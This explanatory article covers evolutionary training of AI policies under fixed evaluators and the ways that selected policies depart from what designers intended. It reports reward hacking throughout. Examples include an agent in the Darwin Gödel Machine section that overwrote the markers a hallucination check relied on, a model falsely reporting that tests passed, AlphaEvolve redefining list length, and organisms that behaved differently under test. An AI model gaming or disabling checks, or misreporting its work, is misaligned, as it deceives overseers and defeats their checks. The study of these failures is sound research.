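# Evolutionary training of AI policies under a fixed evaluator: what it keeps and how that departs from intent

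## How evolutionary training works with a fixed evaluator

Evolutionary training produces an AI policy by repeated copying, alteration and scoring. A policy is whatever maps an AI system's inputs to its actions. It can be the weights of a neural network, a computer program, or a language model together with its prompts and tools. The designer keeps a population of policies. An evaluator, which may be a reward function, a simulator, a test suite or a learned judge, gives each policy a numerical score. A selection rule uses the scores to set how many copies each policy gets, so that high scorers tend to leave more descendants than low scorers. The training program then alters the copies, at random or by combining parts of two, and each altered copy is a new variant. The evaluator scores the variants and the process repeats.

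Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field's earlier work, trace the method to Darwin's theory of natural selection and point out that it requires little from the designer, only a way to represent candidates so that a program can alter them and a function to score them. When the alterations are random, the score is the main way the designer's wishes influence the population.

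### One generation by hand

The survey by Moriarty and colleagues uses a problem small enough to work through on paper. An agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid, with columns a to e and rows 1 to 5, and moves right or down until it leaves the grid. Each cell it enters is worth between −5 and 4 points. A policy assigns "right" or "down" to each of the 25 cells, so there are about 34 million possible policies, and the best score 17 points. The survey gives a sample population of five policies, with scores of 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16.

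A common selection rule copies policies in proportion to their scores. The five scores add up to 61, so each draw of a parent picks policy 3 with probability 17/61. Five draws fill the next generation.

| Policy | Score | Chance per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 9 | 15% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 17 | 28% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 11 | 18% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 16 | 26% | 1.31 |

Suppose the draws fall on policies 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, which eliminates policies 1 and 2. One copy of policy 3 then swaps its column-a instructions with those of policy 4 (a "crossover"). The variant with column a from policy 3 and everything else from policy 4 scores 16, and the variant with the opposite combination scores 9. Next, a single instruction in one copy of policy 5 changes from right to down in cell c3 (a "mutation"), and that variant scores 17. With one unchanged copy each of policies 3 and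 5, the new scores are 17, 17, 16, 16 and 9, and the average has risen from 12.2 to 15.

Policy 4 in the crossover scored only 11, yet its instructions for columns b to e were nearly as good as the best in the population. Its first move was down, so it ran along the left and bottom edges and never entered most of the cells where those instructions applied, which meant its score didn't measure how good they were.

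### Scoring the whole policy

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single policy by working out which of its actions deserve credit. On the same grid, Q-learning, a standard method, learns a value for every pair of cell and move. In cell b2, it learns values of 15 for moving right and 8 for moving down, because the cell below carries a five-point penalty. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning baseline in the lander experiments below, trains neural networks in a comparable way, by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected.

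The evolutionary loop never computes a value for a single move. Policies that go down from b2 collect less in total and leave fewer copies, so that instruction becomes rarer. Moriarty and colleagues call this implicit credit assignment, in contrast to the explicit credit assignment in Q-learning. A textbook section, artint.info's *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms*, objects that the method uses experience very wastefully, because it waits for the agent to finish and then judges the policy as a whole. A bad instruction can also persist for generations in a policy whose other moves are good. But the method only needs a policy that runs and an evaluator that returns a total, so it works on programs, where there may be no gradient to follow.

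Several families of methods share this loop. Genetic algorithms, like the one in the grid example, encode each policy as a string, then cross and mutate the strings. Evolution strategies work on vectors of parameters. In the version that *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* (2022) describes, the program samples a batch of vectors from a probability distribution, scores them, and updates the distribution using the highest-scoring ones. Population-based training runs several ordinary learners side by side and occasionally overwrites a weak one with an altered copy of a strong one.

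In the newest family of methods, a language model reads one or more parents and writes a new program, prompt or agent. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes another such system, whose evaluator returns a score together with logs and traces that the model can use. Variation is no longer blind in these systems, because the model applies its knowledge of programming. The task description in the prompt also gives the designer a second way, besides the evaluator, to specify what they want.

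### A lunar lander written as code

LunarLander is a routine test problem in control research in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. According to *Lunar Lander*, its documentation page in the Gymnasium software library, the policy receives eight numbers (position, velocity, angle, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground) and chooses among four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. Reward rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and becomes more upright. Each leg on the ground earns 10 points, and each frame of main-engine fire loses 0.3. The last step adds 100 points for coming to rest or subtracts 100 for a crash. An episode, or one full attempt, counts as solved at 200 points or more.

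Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, evolved controllers for this craft as ordinary Python functions. The language model GPT-4o wrote the initial population of ten and all later variants. Each controller's score was the total reward per episode, averaged over K episodes, as is usual in this field.

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \frac{G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_K}{K}$$

Here π is the policy, and G_k is the total reward from episode k when π flies the craft. Guo and colleagues set K to 10. A program that raised an error or returned an invalid action got the minimum score.

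The study compared three ways of prompting the model. With about 45 model calls each, two of them produced controllers averaging under 10 points. The third, which also fed back episode statistics, typical failures and hints about the task, reached 66.6. A longer run of the third method, with 200 calls, produced an easy-to-follow 59-line program that averaged 143.6. High up, the program fires the main engine only when the craft falls faster than a set limit, and otherwise corrects tilt. In the middle band, it uses a tighter speed limit and also cancels sideways drift. Near the ground, it brakes even earlier and steers for the pad.

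PPO, trained for a million steps, averaged 214, comfortably more than the evolved program. But the evolved program passed 200 points in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO. If the evolved program's average and success rate come from the same episodes, its failures must have averaged 12 points or less, which fits Guo and colleagues' description of evolved code as succeeding decisively or failing completely. They report no spread for the longer run, and if the rates rest on ten episodes each, the gap is a single landing. A designer who wants as many landings as possible would keep the evolved program, but a rule that selects on average reward would discard it for PPO's policy.

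A variant's score differs from its true value, which is how well it does what the designer wanted, whether or not anyone measures it. The success rate doesn't measure true value either. It is the share of runs in which the same reward passes a threshold, so a gentle landing that burned too much fuel could count as a failure.

An average score can also hide where a policy does badly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Average Performance*, tested lander controllers from three standard code-evolution methods on 50 starting states. The controllers averaged between 201 and 242, all above the success mark, but on the worst tenth of the starts they averaged between 88 and 159. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, treats such gaps as normal in the field, where designers typically specify a fixed and fairly simple objective that stands in for something they care about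 more.

### Selection and retention

Because the draws are random, the policies that the selection rule favours may not be the ones that remain in the population. In the grid example, policy 3, the best in the population, has the highest expected number of copies, but there is a 20% chance that none of the five draws selects it and it disappears. Policy 1, the worst, has about an even chance of leaving at least one copy.

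Practical systems often use separate rules for choosing parents and for deciding which policies to keep. The lander program of Guo and colleagues has one step that selects parents and another that decides which policies the offspring replace. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, choose parents by rank, with a probability that falls exponentially down the ranking but never reaches zero. Only the sixteen highest scorers go through to the next generation. Liu and colleagues keep every candidate they have scored in a database, but their program picks only a few as parents, so a policy can stay there until the end of the run without leaving any descendants. The claim that evolution keeps what scores well is therefore true of some systems and only loosely true of others.

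### Three senses of "fixed"

An evaluator is fixed if its scoring rule does not change in response to what the population does, even if other parts of the training method change. Liu and colleagues, for instance, rewrite their method of choosing and altering parents whenever progress stalls. They call this co-evolution, but their evaluator stays the same. Three quite different arrangements meet the definition of a fixed evaluator.

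A fixed evaluator scores every policy in every generation by the same rule on the same test cases. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, scoring a policy twice gives the same number. The danger is that evolution produces policies suited to those particular cases. Hu, Tong and colleagues evolved lander controllers on five starting states and tested them on ten others, with scores scaled so that anything above 1.00 means a landing in every case. The program they started from scored 0.629 on the five and 0.653 on the ten, so the two sets were about equally hard, for that program at least. After evolution the averages were 1.090 and 0.819, so little more than a third of the gain carried over to the new states. PPO scored lower on the training states, at 1.032, but slightly higher on the others, at 0.846. The gap can be small. In a car-racing task with four training tracks, the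 same evolutionary method scored 98.1 out of 100 in training and 96.4 on new tracks.

A fixed evaluator can keep the same scoring rule but draw new tests from the same distribution each time it scores a policy. LunarLander does this unless someone sets the random seed, because each episode begins with a random push. (Guo and colleagues do not state whether their policies all faced the same ten pushes.) A variant can no longer memorise a list of tests, but its score now depends partly on luck. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves learning algorithms rather than policies, gives an example from MountainCar, where a run either succeeds at around −130 points or fails at exactly −200. One evolved program scored −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten, although neither the program nor the rule had changed. It succeeded in eight of the ten runs, and at that rate about one in ten sets of three runs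 will contain two or more failures.

Scoring each policy over more episodes reduces the effect of luck. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, K, so using sixteen episodes instead of one cuts the error to a quarter but takes sixteen times the work. *EvoRL* (2025), a software framework for this kind of training, compared these two settings on simulated walking robots with populations of 128 and describes the extra episodes as improving accuracy.

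**A learned evaluator with frozen weights.** Sometimes nobody can write down the scoring rule, so people have to rate the policies themselves, and they tire quickly. Lehman notes that this fatigue pushes researchers towards surrogate models, which learn to predict the ratings and then replace the raters. Once the designer stops training such a model, it is a fixed evaluator. It can score the same cases each time or freshly drawn ones.

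Anyone can look up LunarLander's penalty for a frame of engine fire, but a learned judge's rule is spread over its weights, which were fitted to the examples people had rated by the time it was trained. Later generations may contain policies unlike any of those examples. The judge still scores them by the same frozen rule, but no one has checked whether a human rater would agree.

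## How a kept policy can differ from what its designer wanted

Selection responds only to the score, so any route to a high score can keep a variant in the population. Some of those routes are exploits, in which the variant scores high without delivering the true value that the designer meant the score to track. One example is a policy that a frozen judge scores highly but no human rater would like. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably for cases where an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

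Both names describe the result but not its cause. Whoever repairs the training run needs to know the cause, because a better scoring rule won't help if the fault lies in the simulator. Splitting the scoring process into steps makes the fault easier to locate. A simulator, or some other software M, runs a policy π on a set of test cases x and records what happens. A scoring rule R then turns the record into a number.

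$$\text{score}(\pi) = R\big(M(\pi, x)\big)$$

Each part of this expression can fail separately, which gives five kinds of mismatch.

| Mismatch | Where the fault lies | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measure | R rewards something other than what the designer wanted | The score stays high in a flawless simulator and on new cases |
| Bug | M produces results that its programmers did not intend | The high score disappears once someone fixes the software |
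| Test recognition | π behaves differently when x carries signs of a test | The behaviour changes when someone removes those signs |
| Altered or misled evaluator | π changes R, or the information R depends on, without doing the task | An untouched evaluator with its own records gives a lower score |
| Goal misgeneralization | x does not separate the intended goal from a different one | The same rule gives a low score on new cases, although the policy still acts competently |

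A wrong measure, a bug or a misled evaluator can give a high score to a policy that does badly even on the test cases. With test recognition or goal misgeneralization, the policy may do exactly what the designer wanted throughout the test and fail to do so only in use.

### A score that measures the wrong thing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results from researchers who work with evolutionary methods. In one of the oldest, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. He hoped they would develop limbs or snake-like movement, and scored each one on its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted, which carried them further.

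A uniform column of height H that topples without its foot slipping moves its centre sideways by H/2. If the score is the distance the centre moves divided by ten seconds, the column scores H/20, and a column twice as tall scores twice as much, even with no working joints. A mutation that lengthens a block therefore raises the score immediately, while a gait probably needs several joints to move in coordination before it raises the score at all. The error was to treat speed over ten seconds as a measure of walking. The simulated physics was accurate, since a real column would fall in the same way. Sims corrected the error by letting each creature settle at the start of the simulation and rewarding only its motion afterwards.

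A corrected measure can still reward the wrong behaviour. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall, motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which a tower can't raise by standing still. Some of the new winners had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. This improved the score nearly tenfold, but the creatures still didn't jump.

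Software tests have the same weakness. GenProg repairs programs by evolving their code, and it scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, where the score limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

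This also happens outside evolution. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning experiment in which Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more than human players do on average without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues think a slightly different layout of targets would probably have prevented this. If so, whether a scoring rule is adequate can depend on the track, and nobody can judge it from the rule alone.

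### A bug in the simulator or the software

Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment used a reasonable measure but faulty software. Feldt wanted to evolve software to control the equipment that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. An arriving plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the braking pressure on the drums. Programs scored higher when they put less stress on the plane, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

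He could find no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. The evolved controllers created a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does after its highest reading. Because zero force meant zero stress, the simulator recorded a perfect landing.

Feldt's controllers scored well because of an arithmetic bug. If the arithmetic had been corrected, the same scoring rule would have rated them very badly. Sims's problem was the measure itself, since no correction to the physics would have lowered the score of a creature that falls over.

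Sometimes a bug helps only certain designs, and selection then favours them. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a handful of cells. With such large steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision, and the force that pushed them back out made the robot vibrate and drift quickly. Cheney and colleagues had to raise the minimum body size, increase the damping on contact with the ground and change how the simulator chose its time steps.

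The line between a bug and a wrong measure isn't always clear. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model to score each arrangement. The search put every atom at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next run violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. One could describe their model as a simulator with missing physics or as a scoring rule that holds only for plausible arrangements. Dharna and colleagues face the same difficulty in dividing reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments. They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

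### A variant that behaves differently in the test

Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with one another. He wanted to study how populations become robust to harmful mutations. But organisms that performed certain computational tasks could run their code faster and so replicate faster. To keep that effect out of the experiment, he tried to block every mutation that raised an organism's replication rate.

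His system paused at each mutation and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and let the others stay in the population. This fixed evaluator was unusual because it selected against faster replication, which the main environment still favoured. Replication rates held steady at first, then started to rise.

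The test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. They appeared inert in the test, passed it, and replicated quickly once they were back in the population. An organism can do this without any notion of a test, as long as it responds to a pattern of inputs that reliably accompanies the test.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This improved matters, but replication rates still went up. The organisms now performed the profitable tasks only some of the time, at random. Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that performs a task half the time. It has a 50% chance of getting through the test without performing the task, and once in the population it has a 50% chance of performing it and replicating faster. More generally,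 if an organism performs the task with probability p on each occasion, the chance that it both passes the test and benefits afterwards is

$$(1-p)\,p$$

This is zero for an organism that always or never performs the task, and reaches its maximum of one quarter when p is one half. (The formula is a simplification, but it shows why chance behaviour pays under such a test.)

The organisms could no longer recognise the test, because no input distinguished it from the main environment. The test could still miss a random behaviour, because it sampled that behaviour too few times. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

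### An altered or misled evaluator

A scoring rule can stay fixed while the files, logs or images it depends on change. In one set of GenProg experiments, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the scoring function gave full marks whenever the files were missing.

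Deleting the files gave every candidate full marks, so the program responsible gained no advantage and selection could not distinguish it from its rivals. If each candidate had received its own copy of the files, the deletion would have raised only one score, and the selection rule would have spread the behavior through the population.

Newer systems use a language model to write the variants, which allows more elaborate changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolved coding agents, each made of ordinary program code around a language model with frozen weights. A parent agent produces a variant by editing its own code. In the main experiments, agents were scored by the share of programming tasks they solved, but in one run the aim was to fix a specific fault. When its input became very long, the model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) tended to write out a tool command and an invented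 result as plain text. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To detect this, Zhang and colleagues inserted markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. They searched the model's plain text for those markers, because a marker there meant the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn up to one point per task for avoiding such imitation. Only an agent that had avoided it could earn up to one more point on that task for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

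In a run of 150 iterations, one agent, node 114, scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had replaced the code that wrote the markers the check relied on, despite instructions not to change them. The check therefore found no invented tool results, although the model still produced them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, so node 114 defeated the check without seeing its code.

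Node 96 scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the logging to detect invented tool calls more reliably. They then tried several remedies, including code that deleted an invented call from the text after confirming that no tool had run. Deleting the text also deletes the evidence, but the second point for each task depended on real tool use, which offers some protection against an agent that merely tidies its output. Zhang and colleagues judge that node 96 somewhat reduced the problem without "objective hacking", their term for an exploit. A rule that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded node 96 in favor of node 114.

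*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve over three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The evaluation function was separate code that AlphaEvolve could not modify, but one mathematician reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve works in Python, where a program can define its own kind of list and choose what length it reports to other code. An evaluation function that relied on this length to count the items in a solution would accept whatever number the program supplied.

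GenProg's list really was empty and passed because the test was weak, whereas the redefined list gave false information to a test that might otherwise have been adequate.

AlphaEvolve's interface included a critique agent, a language model that examined each experiment's setup before the run. Its instructions described known reward hacks. Bäuerle and colleagues considered it effective at catching common patterns, but they concede that the evidence for their diagnostic tools is limited. New hacks still often appeared during runs, and one user said that when a run seemed to be going well, the system was often cheating. This kind of check can only look for weaknesses similar to those someone has already seen.

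Using a human evaluator does not necessarily prevent this. In another reinforcement learning experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people compared pairs of video clips and judged which came closer to showing a robot hand grasping an object. The trained robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers then added visual cues to help the judges estimate depth.

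*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) reports a case that looks like an attack on the evaluator but has a different cause. The paper compares its own evolutionary system, also called RoboPhD, with GEPA and an adaptation of Autoresearch. The Autoresearch adaptation works on one program at a time in a single long session and keeps an edit only if it improves results on a set of validation cases. In one task, a program had to finish a computing job before a deadline at the lowest cost. At each step it could rent cheap machines that the provider might withdraw, rent expensive machines that were always available, or wait. The score was the negative of the cost in dollars.

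During development, Autoresearch produced a program that read the future availability of the cheap machines directly from the simulator's internal state. It scored −85.4. The best legitimate program in the final comparison, also from Autoresearch, scored −87.6, and the starting program scored −96.5. The cheating program had falsified nothing, and the simulator had charged it correctly for each choice. But it relied on information that no real scheduler could have and that the simulator should never have exposed. This was a bug under the definitions used here. Borthwick and colleagues removed it by redesigning the interface so that programs could no longer reach the simulator's internals.

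### A goal that fits only the training cases

Selection can keep a policy that does the wrong thing in use even when the scoring rule is right, the simulator is accurate and the evaluator is intact. Suppose a version of the lunar lander gives the controller the position of the landing pad as an extra input, but the pad is at the centre of the map in every training episode. A controller that steers toward the pad and one that steers toward the centre would fly the same routes and earn the same scores, so selection could keep either one. If the designer later uses the centre-seeking controller on a map with the pad off to one side, it will still brake smoothly, stay upright and land gently, but at the centre of the map instead of on the pad.

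In goal misgeneralization, a policy still acts competently in new situations, but toward an outcome that matched the intended one only during training. "Goal" here describes a pattern in the policy's behaviour, without yet implying anything about its internal workings.

Testing the lander on a map where the pad has moved would distinguish this problem from a wrong measure. The original rule rewards closeness to the pad, so the centre-seeking controller would score badly. Sims's creatures would still score well on any new patch of flat ground, because his rule rewarded falling over wherever it happened. The problem also differs from test recognition, because the controller aims for the centre in both training and use, whereas Ofria's organisms changed their behaviour when the test inputs arrived.

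Running more episodes of the same kind doesn't help distinguish the two controllers. As long as the pad stays at the centre, they will earn equal scores over ten episodes or ten thousand, and which one survives depends on chance and on how easily mutation produces each. Adding a few unusual cases may not help much either. If the pad is off-centre in one episode out of a hundred, and each evaluation uses ten episodes, about 90% of evaluations (0.99¹⁰) contain no episode that could distinguish the controllers. If the centre-seeking controller loses 100 points whenever the pad has moved, the expected difference in average score is one point, which random variation between episodes can easily hide.

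Evolved policies often fail on new cases without having the wrong goal. Hu and colleagues evolved lander controllers on five starting states, and the controllers lost much of their advantage on new ones. This was overfitting, a loss of skill outside the training cases. There is no sign that the controllers were steering toward a different target.

Lehman and colleagues' collection includes a less clear-cut case from Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune. They wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn, during a single lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation so that evolution couldn't build the answer into the network. Evolution produced high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison had appeared in strict alternation, so a network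 that alternated between eating and not eating was right every time.

The score was correct for every object the networks met, so the fault was in the training cases. But if the objects arrived in random order, a network that only alternated would be right about half the time, no better than guessing. It would have no competence left to use towards another outcome, so overfitting seems the better description. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

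### Exploits and discoveries

All these policies surprised their designers, but some surprises are welcome. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the AlphaGo program played a type of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some players assumed that the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won, and Dharna and colleagues present the move as a genuine discovery. The designers wanted a program that wins at Go, so a strange move that wins under the rules fits their intent.

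Whether an unexpected solution is an exploit depends on its true value, which may take investigation to determine. Babak Hodjat evolved programs for a problem that involves forwarding the right input signal, and obtained solutions with apparently too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected an exploit, so they tested one of the solutions on every possible input, which is feasible only for small problems. It was right each time. The program needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

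Whether an unexpected policy counts as a success or a failure often depends on what the designer wanted. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how many positions on a table it could still move a box to. They expected clumsy pushing, but the evolved controllers struck the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers open, and the robot then held the box firmly and moved it wherever its arm could reach. This would be useful to someone who needed to move a box with a jammed gripper, but it defeated the purpose of testing what a robot can do without grasping.

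A five-in-a-row tournament in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin raises the same question about winning. The students' programs played on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing an extremely distant square on its first move. The opposing programs tried to expand their stored board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network was a legitimate success as a way to win the tournament, at least if the rules allowed any square, but it failed as an attempt to evolve a good player. AlphaGo's opponent could respond to the move on the board, so AlphaGo's designers never had to choose between those two aims.

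Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large repertoire of walking styles for a six-legged robot so that it could keep moving after damage. They sorted the styles by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that the category with all six feet at 0% would stay empty. Evolution filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution, and a robot that can't use its feet does need another way to move. But the robot scored 0% only because the simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second, when it was still flipping over. That seems a reasonable choice for measuring a steady gait. Sims had included the opening seconds in his scoring, and got creatures that did nothing but fall.

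Some solutions are both useful and defective. Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip until it could perfectly distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. Parts of the circuit that seemed disconnected turned out to matter, apparently through electromagnetic effects that a human designer would not have thought to use. The circuit revealed something new about what chips can do, but it was a poor design to manufacture because it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on quirks of that particular chip.

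Another of the collected anecdotes describes an evolved organism with a similar limitation. Laura Grabowski and colleagues rewarded organisms for following a trail of nutrients and penalised steps off it. The organisms couldn't sense the end of the trail, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. Lehman and colleagues present this as an elegant solution. It is elegant for that trail, but on a longer one the same count would presumably make the organism stop with food still ahead.

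To judge whether a solution is acceptable, it makes more sense to ask whether the designer would still want it after learning how it works than whether the designer had forbidden it. Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. The result met every formal requirement and outperformed two earlier designs by a factor of two, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had limited the thickness because no expert would have considered such a lens.

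That answer can change as the designer learns more. Bäuerle and colleagues use "intentmaking" to describe how their mathematicians worked out their objectives by running an experiment, seeing what AlphaEvolve produced and revising the specification. A result that met the aim as first stated could show the user what they had left out. This makes true value harder to pin down, since part of what the designer wanted may become clear only after a policy has failed to provide it. Because the aim can change, designers can also be tempted to call an embarrassing exploit a discovery after the fact, or to dismiss a valid solution because it looks odd.

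### What the anecdotes can establish

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes. Dharna and colleagues present 26, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. Together, the collections show that exploits occur in many kinds of system and surprise experienced researchers.

Anecdotes about exploits can't show how often they occur, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. Lehman and colleagues judge that a gap between the intended goal and the score is probably the most common way evolution surprises its users, and they suggest surveying researchers to measure how common surprises are.

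It isn't clear whether the collections overstate or understate how common exploits are. The editors wanted striking stories, which makes exploits look more common than they are. But Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers tend to report only their final, successful experiments. Many exploits therefore go unpublished, and any that nobody notices can't be reported.

Studies of individual systems come slightly closer to giving a rate for reward hacking. Bäuerle and colleagues call it a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but give no count, although they logged all 2,300 configurations. Borthwick and colleagues report that neither RoboPhD nor GEPA found the simulator's future data in more than 20 preliminary runs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of finding it, 20 runs would all miss it about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With a 14% chance per run, they would all miss it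 about 5% of the time. These runs are therefore only weak evidence that the two systems would avoid the exploit in longer use.

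## How selecting on a score changes traits that are not scored

A designer who finds a single exploit, such as node 114 or GenProg's empty list, knows little about the rest of the population. If selection depends only on the score, the population's mean true value could rise, fall or stay the same. The same is true of any other unscored trait, such as program length or how a controller behaves on maps it has not encountered.

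Natural selection acts through survival and reproduction, but it also changes other traits that vary with them. Biologists faced this problem first, and they have an equation for it that is exact for one generation.

### The Price equation

In *Selection and Covariance*, Price (1970) derived the equation for gene frequencies but pointed out that it also applies outside genetics. One of Price's examples is a course that some students fail. If the chance of passing varies with IQ, and nobody's IQ changes during the course, the equation gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who start the course and those who pass it.

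The derivation below follows Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Suppose policy i makes up a share q_i of the population and leaves w_i copies, which biologists call its fitness. If the mean number of copies is w̄, the share of the next generation that descends from policy i is

$$q_i' = q_i\,\frac{w_i}{\bar w}$$

Any numerical trait z has the value z_i in policy i and averages z_i' among that policy's descendants, so Δz_i = z_i' − z_i is the average change from parent to descendant. The change in the population mean is the new mean minus the old one, and adding and subtracting Σ q_i' z_i splits this difference into two sums.

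$$\Delta\bar z=\sum q_i'z_i'-\sum q_iz_i=\sum (q_i'-q_i)\,z_i+\sum q_i'\,\Delta z_i$$

Substituting the definition of q_i' and multiplying by w̄ gives the usual form.

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive when policies with more of the trait than average tend to leave more copies than average. Price suggested drawing a scatter diagram with one point for each parent, the trait on the horizontal axis and the number of offspring on the vertical axis. The change due to selection is proportional to the slope of the best-fitting straight line, even when the points lie far from it, and to the variance of the trait. Selection therefore can't change the mean of a trait that has the same value in every policy.

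The transmission term, E(wΔz), measures how the trait changes between parent and copy, giving more weight to parents with more copies. In evolutionary training, these changes come mostly from mutation and crossover. If the copies are exact, the term is zero.

If policies are copied exactly, one round of selection raises mean true value only if true value covaries positively with the number of copies a policy leaves. The score matters only through its effect on that number. Expecting selection on the score to improve true value therefore assumes that the covariance is positive in the particular population being selected. A designer could check this on a sample of policies, given some way to measure their true value.

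### Four policies, one of them an exploit

In the following population, the selection rule copies each policy exactly in proportion to its score. Policy 4, an exploit, has the highest score and the lowest true value.

| Policy | Score | True value | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 25% | 30% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 40% |

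The mean score rises from 2.5 to 3.0, while the mean true value falls from 4.0 to 3.5. The Price equation gives the same change in mean true value. The covariance between score and true value is −1.25, and dividing it by the mean score of 2.5 gives −0.5.

Without policy 4, the same rule raises mean true value from 5.0 to 5.17, so a single exploit turns a gain in true value into a loss. The score rises either way, by 20% with the exploit in the population and by 17% without it. A designer who saw only the scores would probably prefer the run in which true value fell.

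Mean true value falls whenever policy 4's true value is below 4.33, so policy 4 doesn't have to be this bad to lower the mean. If its true value were 4, the same as policy 1's, the mean would still fall from 4.75 to 4.70, because the rule would give the largest share to a policy of below-average true value.

The exploit does have to be common enough, though. If the other three policies divide the rest of the population equally, the covariance stays positive as long as the exploit makes up less than one twenty-fourth of the total, or about 4%. Below that level, mean true value rises even though the exploit is spreading faster than anything else. (This example leaves out luck in the scores and very strong selection, which bring problems of their own.)

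### What happens between parent and copy

Mutation can cancel a gain from selection. Suppose the three policies without the exploit undergo the same selection, but each copy loses 0.2 points of true value on average. Selection adds 0.17 and mutation subtracts 0.2, so mean true value falls by about 0.03 even though the covariance is positive.

Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, measured both terms of the equation in a population of 400 self-copying programs on the Avida platform. The programs, each 100 instructions long, evolved for 14,000 generations in an unchanging environment that rewarded nine logical operations. The trait was an estimate of how much information about the environment each program contained. On average the covariance term was positive and the transmission term was negative, since most mutations damage instructions that a program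 needs. As a control, they also tracked the difference in frequency between two "no operation" instructions, which should not affect reproduction. For this difference, neither term was detectably different from zero.

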